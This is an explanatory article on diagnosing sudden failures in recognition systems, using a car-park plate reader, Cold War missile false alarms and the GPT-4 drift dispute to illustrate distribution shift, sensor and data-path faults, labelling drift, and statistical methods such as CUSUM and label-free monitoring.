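# Why reliable recognition systems suddenly fail, and how the cause is found

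## How a recognition system works and what can change in it

An automated recognition system uses sensor data to judge what is present, such as a face, a tumour, a pedestrian or the characters on a number plate. Many such systems work for months with few errors, but some then begin to fail within a day or even an hour. Finding the cause takes investigation, because quite different events can produce the same wrong answers. Someone may have replaced the camera or a piece of software that processes its images. The traffic in front of the camera may have changed, or the people who check the answers may have begun to count errors differently. It is also possible that nothing changed, and that the system received a kind of case it could never have handled.

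### From scene to decision

In a car park's recognition system, for example, a camera at the entrance photographs the number plate of each arriving car, and a barrier opens for permit holders.

The sensor consists of the lens, the infrared lamp, the light-sensitive chip and the camera's software, which sets the exposure, sharpens edges and compresses the picture. The data path is every step that carries and transforms the data between the sensor and the model. In the car park, a cable carries the picture to a computer, where a program unpacks it, crops out the plate, scales the cropped image to a standard size and converts the brightness of each pixel into a number between 0 and 1. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the grid of pixel values and returns a score for every possible character in every position. For the third position,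 it might return 0.97 for B, 0.02 for 8 and tiny scores for the rest.

To turn scores into a decision, the software compares them with a threshold set by the operator, for instance 0.90. If the best score in each position reaches the threshold, the software looks the plate up in the list of permits and opens the barrier for a match. Otherwise, it calls an attendant. Opening the barrier or calling the attendant is the action. "Recognition system" means the whole chain from sensor to decision, including the model. An investigator who tests only the model can find nothing wrong with it when the fault is in the program that scales the picture.

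The choice of threshold is a compromise between missed cases and false alarms. Satellites that watch for the heat of missile launches must be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals, as US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers therefore had to keep checking detections. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences over events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America.

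Thresholds also help explain why a slow cause can produce an abrupt failure. Suppose that clean plates score between 0.93 and 0.94, and that a film of dirt on the lens lowers every score by 0.01 each week. The barrier opens as before for three weeks, then stops opening for almost everyone during the fourth. The dirt built up steadily, but the scores were so close together that nearly all of them fell below the threshold at about the same time.

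### Where the figure for reliability comes from

A training program sets the model's parameters using thousands of pictures that engineers have collected. Each picture has a label, which is the string of characters that a person typed after looking at it. The program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's scores agree better with the labels. The engineers then test the model on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. If it reads 9,900 of 10,000 correctly, they report an accuracy of 99 percent. For a system that searches for one thing, such as a tumour, they report its sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that it finds, and its rate of false alarms.

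Such a figure is an average over the test pictures, and it will hold next year only if next year's pictures are similar. Suppose 95 percent of the test pictures were taken in daylight, where the system reads 99.5 percent of plates correctly, and 5 percent in darkness, where it reads 89.5 percent correctly. The average is 99 percent. If a theatre then opens next door and half the cars arrive after dark, accuracy falls to 94.5 percent. The attendant now deals with five and a half times as many errors per thousand cars, even though the system has not changed.

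Once the system is in use, the labels that would reveal such a fall often come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan default, which a lender learns of only months after the decision to lend. Some outcomes are never discovered, and a misread plate may be noticed only when a driver disputes a bill. Operators who plan ahead therefore keep a reference set of inputs with trusted labels, on which they can rerun the system later.

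### True values and recorded values

The car park's computer holds only files, and an investigator who has nothing else to work from can easily forget that they differ from the cars themselves. Leest and colleagues use a distinction from statistics to separate what is real from what is recorded. X is the true scene, which at the car park means the plate with its mud, its angle and the light that falls on it. X* is the recording of that scene, the grid of numbers that the model receives. Y is the true class, the characters that the licensing authority issued, and Y* is the recorded label, the characters that the clerk typed. The model computes its answer from X* alone. The operator compares that answer with Y*, which matches Y only if the clerk typed the characters correctly.

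Changes can arise in several places. Three quantities describe the world: P(X) is how often each kind of scene occurs, P(Y) is how often each class occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each class given the scene (the bar means "given"). P(X*|X) describes which recording a given scene produces, and it depends on the sensor and the data path. P(Y*|Y) describes which label a given true class receives, and it depends on the clerks. The machinery that turns a recording into an action, chiefly the model and its threshold, can also change when someone alters it or a part breaks.

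Sensor drift is a change in P(X*|X) that arises in the sensor or its software. It can be gradual, as when dirt builds up on the lens, or sudden, as when a manufacturer's update sharpens edges more strongly. A fault in the data path also changes P(X*|X), but after the image leaves the camera. For example, a new version of the scaling program might blur the file. Labelling drift is a change in P(Y*|Y). If a new contractor tells the clerks to type the regional code as well, the operator's count of "wrong" readings may rise overnight even though the barrier still opens for the same cars. Leest and colleagues note that this kind of change affects only the measurement of performance. If somebody retrains the model on the new labels, however, the drift affects the model too.

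Their main example is a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening drops sharply. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a step that joins two tables may have failed to match some users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. These users listen as much as ever and are no more likely to leave. Recorded listening (X*) falls in both cases, but actual listening (X) falls only in the first.

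The failed join can also mislead an investigation. Before the fault, a recorded activity of zero meant a person who had stopped listening. After it, many of the zeros belong to keen listeners. The same recorded value now goes with a different outcome, so P(Y|X*) has changed although P(Y|X) has not, and anyone who works from the recordings alone will wrongly conclude that the behaviour of subscribers has changed. In experiments reported in the same paper, estimates of accuracy were wrong when they assumed the wrong source of the change. The size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to the harm it does. According to the paper, a failed join that wipes out a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in one other column may harm it a great deal.

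### Three ways for the world to shift

Distribution shift is a change in the cases that the world presents, or in how their appearance relates to their true class. The usual definitions sort such changes by what varies and what stays fixed. They rest on the fact that one can break up the joint distribution of scenes and classes in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) contrasts covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, with prevalence shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same scene now belongs to a different class or has different class probabilities.

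The theatre next door caused a covariate shift. The system received more dark scenes, but the relationship between a scene and its characters stayed the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the entire population, from local covariate shift, which affects only certain regions. A local shift can make the results much worse for one group of cars while barely changing the average across all cars.

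Prevalence shift is less intuitive, so a numerical example helps. Suppose that B and 8 are equally common in the third place on the plate, and that mud leaves a certain ambiguous shape on 4 percent of Bs and 2 percent of 8s. A character with that shape is a B with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 67 percent, so a well-trained model reads it as B. Then the authority issues a new series, and 8 becomes nine times as common as B in the third place. Mud still leaves the shape on the same percentages of Bs and 8s, so P(X|Y) is unchanged. But the probability that the shape is a B is now (0.1 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 18 percent. The old model still reads the shape as B, which is now wrong about four times out of five.

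If the diagnosis is right, the repair is simple and requires no retraining. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old and then rescaling them to add up to one. For the muddy plate, this lowers the probability from 67 percent to 18 percent.

As an example of concept shift, suppose that number plates print the letter O and the digit zero with the same shape, so only the position tells them apart. The authority then starts a series with a digit where older plates had a letter. A scene that used to mean O now means zero or, while both series are on the road, means zero with some probability. A better camera cannot fix this, because the picture no longer contains the answer. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives two examples from lending.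 A model that rates borrowers by income may slowly fail as wages rise across an economy, which is covariate shift, while a sudden change in loan policy is concept shift. Because rules can change from one day to the next, concept shift is a natural cause to suspect when errors start at a definite date, but it is not the only possible one, as the new number-plate series showed.

### Loose words and overlapping definitions

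The literature does not use these terms consistently. "Drift" and "shift" have no agreed difference. Some writers keep "drift" for gradual change, but *SHIFT15M* (2021), a paper presenting a dataset of fashion images, defines "covariate shift" and "concept drift" in the same list. Prevalence shift is also called prior probability shift, label shift, target shift and global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). The name "label shift" is easily confused with labelling drift, in which the true classes do not change. The paper on credit scoring found that some studies use "concept shift" for every kind of distribution shift, and criticized the "inconsistent terminology". *Shift Happens* uses "concept shift" only for cases in which P(X) or P(Y) stays the same.

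Prevalence shift is sometimes defined incorrectly. The standard condition is that it preserves P(X|Y), but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) says that it preserves P(Y|X). The muddy plate shows that one can stay fixed while the other changes. The paper's wording also undercuts its distinction between prevalence shift and covariate shift. The frequency of a class, P(Y), is the sum of P(Y|X) times P(X) over all scenes, so if P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only when P(X) does, and that is covariate shift. The error seems confined to the definition, because the experiments created prevalence shift by resampling images to a chosen mix of classes, which preserves the appearance of each class as the standard condition requires.

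Roschewitz and colleagues also count a change of scanner as covariate shift, because it alters the look of the images. That is reasonable for detecting whether incoming images differ from the old ones. But it groups a new scanner with new patients, and someone looking for the cause needs to separate them because they require different repairs. When X and X* are kept separate, a new scanner is a change in P(X*|X) and is classed as a sensor change.

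The definitions of prevalence shift and covariate shift can overlap, even when stated correctly. If every scene determines its class with certainty, as clean plates with distinct characters do, a change in the frequency of the characters leaves both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged and so meets both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* avoids this overlap by limiting the term "covariate shift" to cases where P(X|Y) also changes. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Trusted labels for a sample of the new cases help a great deal, because an investigator can use them to compare P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) directly with their old values.

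The right repair depends on the type of shift. Recalibrating the model's outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that doing the same under covariate shift may drastically worsen both calibration and clinical results. Adjusting the images to look like the old ones can help after a change of scanner but not after a change in prevalence. Both shifts can also happen together, for example when a new scanner and a new group of patients arrive in the same month, and then neither remedy is enough by itself.

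### Failure without any change

A rare-event failure is an error on a kind of case that the system could never handle, but that had not come up before or had gone unnoticed. It can happen without any change in P(X), the recording, the labels or the model. Suppose the car park's software fails when a car tows a trailer with its own number plate, and one arrival in 100,000 has such a trailer. A test on 10,000 pictures has a 90 percent chance of containing none. At 1,000 cars a day, the first will arrive after about 100 days on average. The operator then sees an unexplained error after three months of good service, although the software would have failed on such a trailer on the first day too.

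A single trailer causes one error, but a rare condition that lasts for a while causes many. For example, the setting sun may shine straight down the entrance lane for ten days a year, and every plate photographed on those evenings comes out white. Whether to call this a rare event or a covariate shift depends partly on the period used for comparison. The mix of scenes has changed compared with last week, but not compared with a whole year.

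When a kind of scene that previously had zero probability begins to occur, P(X) has changed, but it makes no sense to ask whether P(Y|X) has changed for those scenes. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives the mathematical reason. Data determine a conditional probability only for inputs that occur, so the old value for these scenes is arbitrary and can't be meaningfully compared with the new one. If an investigator finds a foreign plate of a design absent from all earlier records, there is no point in debating covariate versus concept shift, because the system had no basis for an answer.

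### Four false alarms

Missile warning systems are recognition systems that use radars and satellites as sensors, and records of their errors during the Cold War survive. Four of these errors had the same symptom, a warning of attack when no missiles were coming.

In autumn 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon and reported a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, dates the alarm to 5 October and gives the reported certainty as 99.9 percent. Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, date it to 6 September and write that an Air Force captain switched off the transmitter in the affected sector and noted that the echoes stopped.

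On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, falsely showed a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that test data had entered the live system. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) traces the data to software that was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers. The software's output reached the regular display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. The 2012 account also corrects press reports that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape.

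On 3 June 1980, a failed chip replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages that should have reported no missiles. It happened again three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. According to Hart and Goldwater, the chip was in equipment that formatted finished results as messages, after the computer that analysed the data.

On 26 September 1983, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a Soviet satellite system misidentified reflected sunlight as the flames of a handful of missiles. In an analysis posted on armscontrol.ru, Forden, Podvig and Postol suggest that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite because the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up near the autumnal equinox, though they call part of this speculation.

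The Moon and the sunlit clouds caused rare-event failures. The equipment recorded what was in front of it, but its designers had not planned for such a case, and even a score of 99.9 percent means little for a kind of input that nobody allowed for. The alarm of 1979 arose in the data path, where X* no longer had any connection with X. In 1980 the sensors, data path and analysis all worked, and the error arose as the judgement was passed to the people who had to act on it. The officers on duty that June had good clues to this, because the sensors themselves had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts received different numbers.

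The table lists each cause in its pure form. "The recording" stands for P(X*\|X) and "the labelling" for P(Y*\|Y).

| Cause | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of scenes | P(Y\|X), the recording, the labelling, the model |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), the frequency of the classes | P(X\|Y), the recording, the labelling, the model |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X), the class to which a scene belongs | The recording, the labelling, the model; often P(X) |
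| Sensor drift | P(X*\|X), through the sensor or its own software | The world, the later steps of the data path, the labelling, the model |
| Fault or change in the data path | P(X*\|X), after the sensor | The world, the sensor, the labelling, the model |
| Labelling drift | P(Y*\|Y), the label that a true class receives | The world, the recording, the model and its decisions |
| Change in the model, the threshold or the output link | The step from recording to action | The world, the recording, the labelling |
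| Rare-event failure | Nothing; an unhandled kind of case came up or came to notice | The world, the recording, the labelling, the model |

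## Confirming that performance fell, and when

It makes sense to look for a cause only after confirming that the system makes more errors than before. Reported errors can rise even when performance has not fallen, whether by chance, because the operator changed how the system is tested, or because someone noticed a fault that was there from the start.

### A bad day or a real fall

Suppose the car park's operator compares 2,000 readings a day with the true plates, and the system usually gets 1 percent of them wrong. The check then finds 20 errors on an average day. The number varies even if nothing has changed, just as 100 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. If the errors are independent of one another, their number follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of

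√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4

The check therefore finds between 16 and 24 errors on about two days in three. One day it finds 36, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the average. An unchanged system would produce 36 or more errors on only about one day in 1,300, so chance is a poor explanation.

This calculation treats the usual error rate of 1 percent as known. If the operator estimated it from a single earlier day with 20 errors, that count was also subject to chance, and the difference between 20 and 36 is only about 2.2 standard deviations. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but a muddy plate misread on the way in will probably be misread again on the way out. If all errors came in such pairs, the standard deviation would be 6.3, and 36 would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The spread of daily counts over earlier months is a safer guide than the formula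 because it includes the effect of such clustering.

The evidence weakens further when the operator watches many cameras. An operator might have 100 of them, each with 2,000 checked readings a day, and an alarm for any daily count more than three standard deviations above the expected 20 errors. Under a normal distribution, each check has a 0.00135 chance of a false alarm, so the 3,000 checks in a 30-day month would produce about four. That figure is too low because counts of rare errors have a longer upper tail, and the exact binomial figure is nearly eight. Even without a fault, some camera should have a day with at least 36 errors about twice a month. Such a count is therefore strong evidence if someone already had reason to examine that camera, but weak evidence if the camera was picked out because its count was the highest of the hundred.

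A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that chance at 5 percent for the whole month, the operator must wait for a day with 42 errors before raising an alarm. A camera whose error rate has risen by half, to 1.5 percent, would reach 42 errors on only about one day in fifty. Keeping the lower limit and checking again the next day is usually better. The chance that an unchanged camera passes that limit on two given days in a row is about 1 in 150,000, while a camera whose error rate has risen to 1.8 percent passes it on about two days in three.

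Dividing the cases into groups can expose a failure that the overall average hides, but every extra group is also another chance of a false alarm. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of cancer-detection models across groups defined by age, race, breast density, scanner and other attributes. When an attribute had more than two groups, they tested whether the groups differed at all before comparing them in pairs, to reduce the risk of false alarms.

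### When the test is at fault

If attendants used to check a random sample of readings and now check only those that drivers dispute, the measured error rate will rise sharply even though the system works as before. Scoring the same stored readings by both procedures shows how much of the rise comes from the change in procedure. Mistakes in the labels need a separate test. Even an unchanged test can be misleading, as a 2023 dispute over the language model GPT-4 showed.

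In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two fixed versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. They asked both the same 500 questions, each about whether a particular number was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in the March version to 2.4 percent in the June version, while accuracy for the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821.2 characters to 3.8. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but in an example from the paper the June version answered only "No". Chen and colleagues suggested that the missing steps might explain the fall in accuracy.

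Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy on such a test is the share of "yes" answers. It measures sensitivity, as in tumour detection, but not false alarms. They added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and none with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent on the original test and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, yet both score 50 percent on an even mix. The original test had therefore made a change in the default answer look like a lost ability. The missing reasoning was not evidence of a lost ability either, because in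 March GPT-4 typically listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them.

The criticism of the test was right, but the claim that all the versions were "equally awful" may go too far. In a revised paper in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) tested whether the versions could tell primes from composites. The March version scored 84 percent, and they still called the June version poor. If the test had roughly equal numbers of primes and composites, the March version could not have scored 84 percent by always giving the same answer.

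The same dispute included a fall that was real for some users. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted dropped from 52 to 10 percent. The June version tended to put quotation marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not checked whether the code was correct, but agreed that such a change can break products built on the model. At the car park, an output format change that stops the barrier from opening is a failure of the recognition system, even if the model reads plates as well as before. An investigator should therefore report which quantity fell, with separate figures for each true class, before calling the change a loss of accuracy.

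### Old faults that come to light late

Many users had complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, sceptics attributed the complaints to people noticing more of a system's limitations the longer they use it. Similarly, if the car park's bills go out on the first of the month, complaints about four weeks of misread plates can arrive within a few days and look like a sudden failure.

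The operator can avoid this mistake by sorting errors by the date of the reading rather than the date of the complaint. Recent days will then look better than they were, because some of their errors have not yet been found. To compare days fairly, the operator can count only the errors found within a fixed period after each reading, such as 14 days.

Stored pictures allow a stronger test, in which the same people use the same method to check a random sample from before the supposed fall and one from after it. If both samples have the same error rate, the fault is older than the complaints. An earlier audit that found no errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the rule of three, zero errors in 300 readings is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1 percent.

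### Finding the date with a running sum

Once a fall looks real, the next task is to date it. A daily limit is a poor tool for this because it throws away the previous days. The CUSUM control chart, short for "cumulative sum", keeps them. It began in industrial quality control and uses two running totals:

S⁺(i) = max(0, S⁺(i − 1) + x(i) − μ − K)

S⁻(i) = max(0, S⁻(i − 1) + μ − K − x(i))

Here x(i) is the measurement on day i, μ is its usual average, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation, typically half a standard deviation. S⁺ grows when measurements stay high and S⁻ grows when they stay low, and neither can fall below zero. The chart gives an alarm when either total passes a limit H, often four or five standard deviations. For the car park, μ is 20, K is 2.2 and H might be 22. If the error rate rises to 1.3 percent, or 26 errors a day, S⁺ grows by 3.8 a day on average and passes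 the limit in about six days, even though no single day would stand out.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses a series of random values that normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth value on, the true average is about 56.5. The table treats each value as one day's measurement and gives S⁺ in standard deviations, with K = 0.5 and H = 5. The last column is a running total of the differences from 50, with no allowance and no floor at zero.

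| Day | Value | Distance from 50, in standard deviations | S⁺ | Plain running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 | −9.8 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 25.1 |
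| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 34.4 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 47.3 |

No value comes near the three-sigma limit of 65, but S⁺ passes 5 on day 12, which raises the alarm four days after the change.

A common rule places the change point just after S⁺ was last zero. Here that gives day 2, six days too early, because one high value on day 4 kept S⁺ above zero. The plain total gives a better estimate. It rises and falls until day 7 and then rises every day, and the manual of the statistics program JMP says that a shift occurs where the slope changes. The investigator can then recalculate S⁺ with a better allowance. The values from day 8 to day 12 average 58.3, or 1.65 standard deviations above 50. With K set to half that distance, S⁺ is zero on days 5, 6 and 7 and rises above zero on day 8. But the value on day 7 would not be surprising at either level, so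 the investigator can only say that the change came around day 7 or 8.

The textbook also compares how many measurements each method takes, on average, to raise an alarm. When nothing has changed, three-sigma limits on single values give a false alarm every 370 measurements, and the CUSUM chart gives one every 465. After a shift of one standard deviation, the single-value limits take 44 measurements and CUSUM takes 10. After a shift of three standard deviations, the single-value limits are slightly faster, at 2.0 measurements against 2.6, so it is worth running both.

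In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) tested the chart on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. They fed it 100 examinations a day from women without cancer, and after 60 days began smoothing the images with a filter. The share of women whom the model correctly cleared rose from 0.837 to 0.876. With K at half a standard deviation and H at five, CUSUM detected this change in about four days on average, with a false alarm roughly every 990 days. Smaller changes took much longer to detect. In a simulation where the measure fell by 0.03 and normally varied by 0.05, the delay was 26 days at a sensitive setting and 424 days at a strict one.

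The filter improved the measured figure, but the test contained no cancers, so it could not show whether the model had also begun to miss more of them. The prime-number test had the same weakness. The chart also needs an initial period of normal operation to set μ and the standard deviation. If the fault was already present then, it becomes part of the baseline.

### Comparing the date with the log

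Knowing when performance fell narrows the possible causes. Suppose the car park's log records a new version of the picture-scaling program on day 7 and new instructions for the clerks on day 11. If the change point shows that errors increased before the instructions existed, the clerks did not cause the initial rise. Someone who went by the alarm on day 12 would suspect them.

This comparison should include every logged change, such as camera updates, new thresholds, repairs, staff changes and new plate series. Earlier events stay on the list even if their dates do not match exactly, because some causes, like dirt on a lens, take time to act. A match can be a coincidence. If staff log 15 changes in a 30-day month, any two-day window contains one on average. The evidence is much stronger if several sites received the same update on different days and errors rose at each site on the date of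 its update. Some changes are never recorded in the operator's log. For example, Chen and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated its models.

Stored readings can narrow the start of a severe failure to within an hour. If a system makes 2,000 readings spread evenly over a day and normally gets 1 percent of them wrong, it makes about one error an hour, so an hour with 25 errors stands out. A rise in the error rate from 1 to 1.3 percent would be too small to see in hourly counts.

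### Watching the system without labels

All of this requires true classes, which may arrive months late or never. Without them, an investigator can look at the model's scores. If the scores are well calibrated, so that readings with a score of 0.97 are right 97 percent of the time, the average score estimates accuracy. A drop in the average, or a rise in the share of plates that go to the attendant, may be the first sign of a problem.

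But calibration can fail along with the system. After the new number-plate series came in, the model's score for the muddy B stayed as high as before, although most of those readings were now wrong. Scores also stay the same when a character changes its meaning but keeps its shape. Conversely, all scores can fall from 0.99 to 0.95 but remain above the threshold, with the answers still correct.

Another approach is to check whether different models agree. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to give similar answers on inputs that resemble those data, but they can differ on unfamiliar inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on this, called D3M. The model's last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores instead of one fixed set, so the program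 can draw many alternative sets of answers with little computation.

Before deployment, the program takes a batch of m ordinary inputs, draws K alternative sets of answers and calculates how often each set differs from the model's main answers. It keeps the largest disagreement rate. Repeating this with many batches shows how large this maximum normally gets. After deployment, the program does the same with m new inputs and raises an alarm if their maximum is in the top α (for example, 10 percent) of the earlier maximums. It needs no labels for the new inputs and does not have to keep the training data.

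The mathematical guarantee covers an idealized version that searches all models with a low enough error on the training distribution. It assumes two classes and pure covariate shift. If the shift is harmless in the sense defined by the theory, the rate of false alarms is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. That term also grows with the complexity of the model, so for a large neural network the bound may promise nothing. If the shift is harmful, the number of new inputs needed for reliable detection grows with

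1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between the model and any of the alternatives, and ε is the model's ordinary error rate. With ε at 1 percent, a shift with ξ = 0.04 needs 25 times as many inputs as one with ξ = 0.12. There is also a case where more inputs do not help. If the alternatives already disagree with the model on ordinary inputs as much as they ever will on new ones, the method detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it gives false alarms. This can happen when the model was poor to begin with. The practical version of D3M samples alternatives instead of searching them all, which adds noise that the guarantee does not cover.

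Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three collections where the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each method raised an alarm when given 50 unlabelled inputs. Detectron also uses disagreement, but it retrains models during use and needs the original training data. Black Box Shift Detection checks for changes in the model's outputs, and the classifier test trains a second model to tell new inputs from old.

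| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| Black Box Shift Detection | 46 | 12 | 87 |
| Classifier test | 98 | 4 | 59 |

No method was best throughout, and D3M's detection rate varied widely on the heart records, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With only 10 inputs, it caught 38 percent of the harmful shifts in those records. If such a monitor raises no alarm, that is therefore only weak evidence that performance has not fallen.

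An alarm can be just as misleading, because inputs can change without harming performance. If more cars arrive in daylight, for example, the pictures change and accuracy improves. Methods that react to any change in the inputs, such as conformal test martingales, can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a real example in hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to data from later six-month periods. The inputs shifted over time, but performance fell little or not at all, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data that included older patients, performance clearly fell and every method detected the change.

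After an alarm of this kind, the operator still has to get some labels. At the car park, with 2,000 readings from before the alarm and 2,000 from after it, a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 percent would stand out by about 2.6 standard deviations. Both samples have to be random, because if the clerks check only the low-scoring readings after the alarm, they will find more errors whether or not anything has changed.

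## Ruling out a change in the software, the model or the data path

Once the operator has dated the fall, it makes sense to first check what people changed: the programs, the settings, the model and the steps that carry data between them. The investigator can do this by rerunning stored pictures on a computer, often in an afternoon, whereas testing the camera requires a site visit and testing the labels requires paying people to look at pictures again. Those later tests also rely on recorded data, which a fault in the data path would distort. In the music-streaming example, someone who skipped this check could have spent weeks studying a change in listening habits that never happened.

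### How common such faults are

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. A pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares data, trains a model and puts it into use. Most of the outages had more to do with spreading the work over many computers than with machine learning itself.

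Most of the failures in the study were ordinary engineering faults, according to two later accounts, though their figures don't quite match. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, says that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as an error by a scheduling program or data joined incorrectly from several sources. That leaves 36, or 37.5 percent. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, Google engineer McGlohon (2021) puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30 percent and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40 percent. Perhaps some of the 36 failures involved machine learning without being inherent to it.

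However, the study counted outages, not falls in accuracy. Staff soon notice a pipeline that has stopped, but a model that misreads a few more plates may never be counted. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) told reliability engineers that once models are stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, scarce computing resources or the settings under which the model runs. He based this judgement on long experience, not on a count.

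Newer counts have a similar limitation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs large language models. It traced about 60 percent to the program that executes the model, 20 percent to the computers and networks, 16 percent to the model's configuration and 4 percent to operations. But about three-quarters of the incidents produced a general server error, so users mostly got no answer rather than a wrong one. Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid outputs caused by a bad configuration.

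*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, and wrong answers were more common among them. In 14.5 percent of the serious incidents, the service returned poor content or its content filter malfunctioned. The causes of all the serious incidents were infrastructure (27.2 percent), configuration (24.5), code bugs (21.5), incorrect use by customers (14.1) and operators' errors (12.7). Distribution shift is not among these categories, but that is weak evidence that it is rare, because engineers open an incident when a service visibly misbehaves and may never notice a slow loss of accuracy.

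The best argument for examining recent changes first comes from data on outages in general. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the triggers of outages between 2010 and 2017, based on thousands of reports that its engineers wrote after incidents. New program releases triggered 37 percent of the outages and new configurations 31 percent, together about two-thirds. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9 percent and hardware 2 percent.

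### Before anyone repairs the system

The investigator should begin by copying the logs, the recent inputs, the settings and the exact version of every program and model, because many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks. The operator may also want to restore last month's software at once, which is reasonable when drivers are queuing at the barrier, but doing so before the copy is made destroys the evidence.

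Recovery after a rollback does not prove that the change caused the failure, because some failures end by themselves. In the study by Chen, Yan and colleagues, 19.7 percent of the serious incidents ended this way. Ranganathan and colleagues found that staff took no action, or only watched, in 48 percent of the incidents they studied. A stronger test is to put the suspect change back on a spare machine and see whether the errors return.

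The list of changes near the change point may now need more entries. McGlohon suggests looking for changes to programs, configurations and data at the stages that prepare the inputs, train the model and run it. In the car park, the list would include any retraining of the model and any edits to the permit list. It would also include changes by suppliers and other departments, who may not know that the recognition system depends on what they change.

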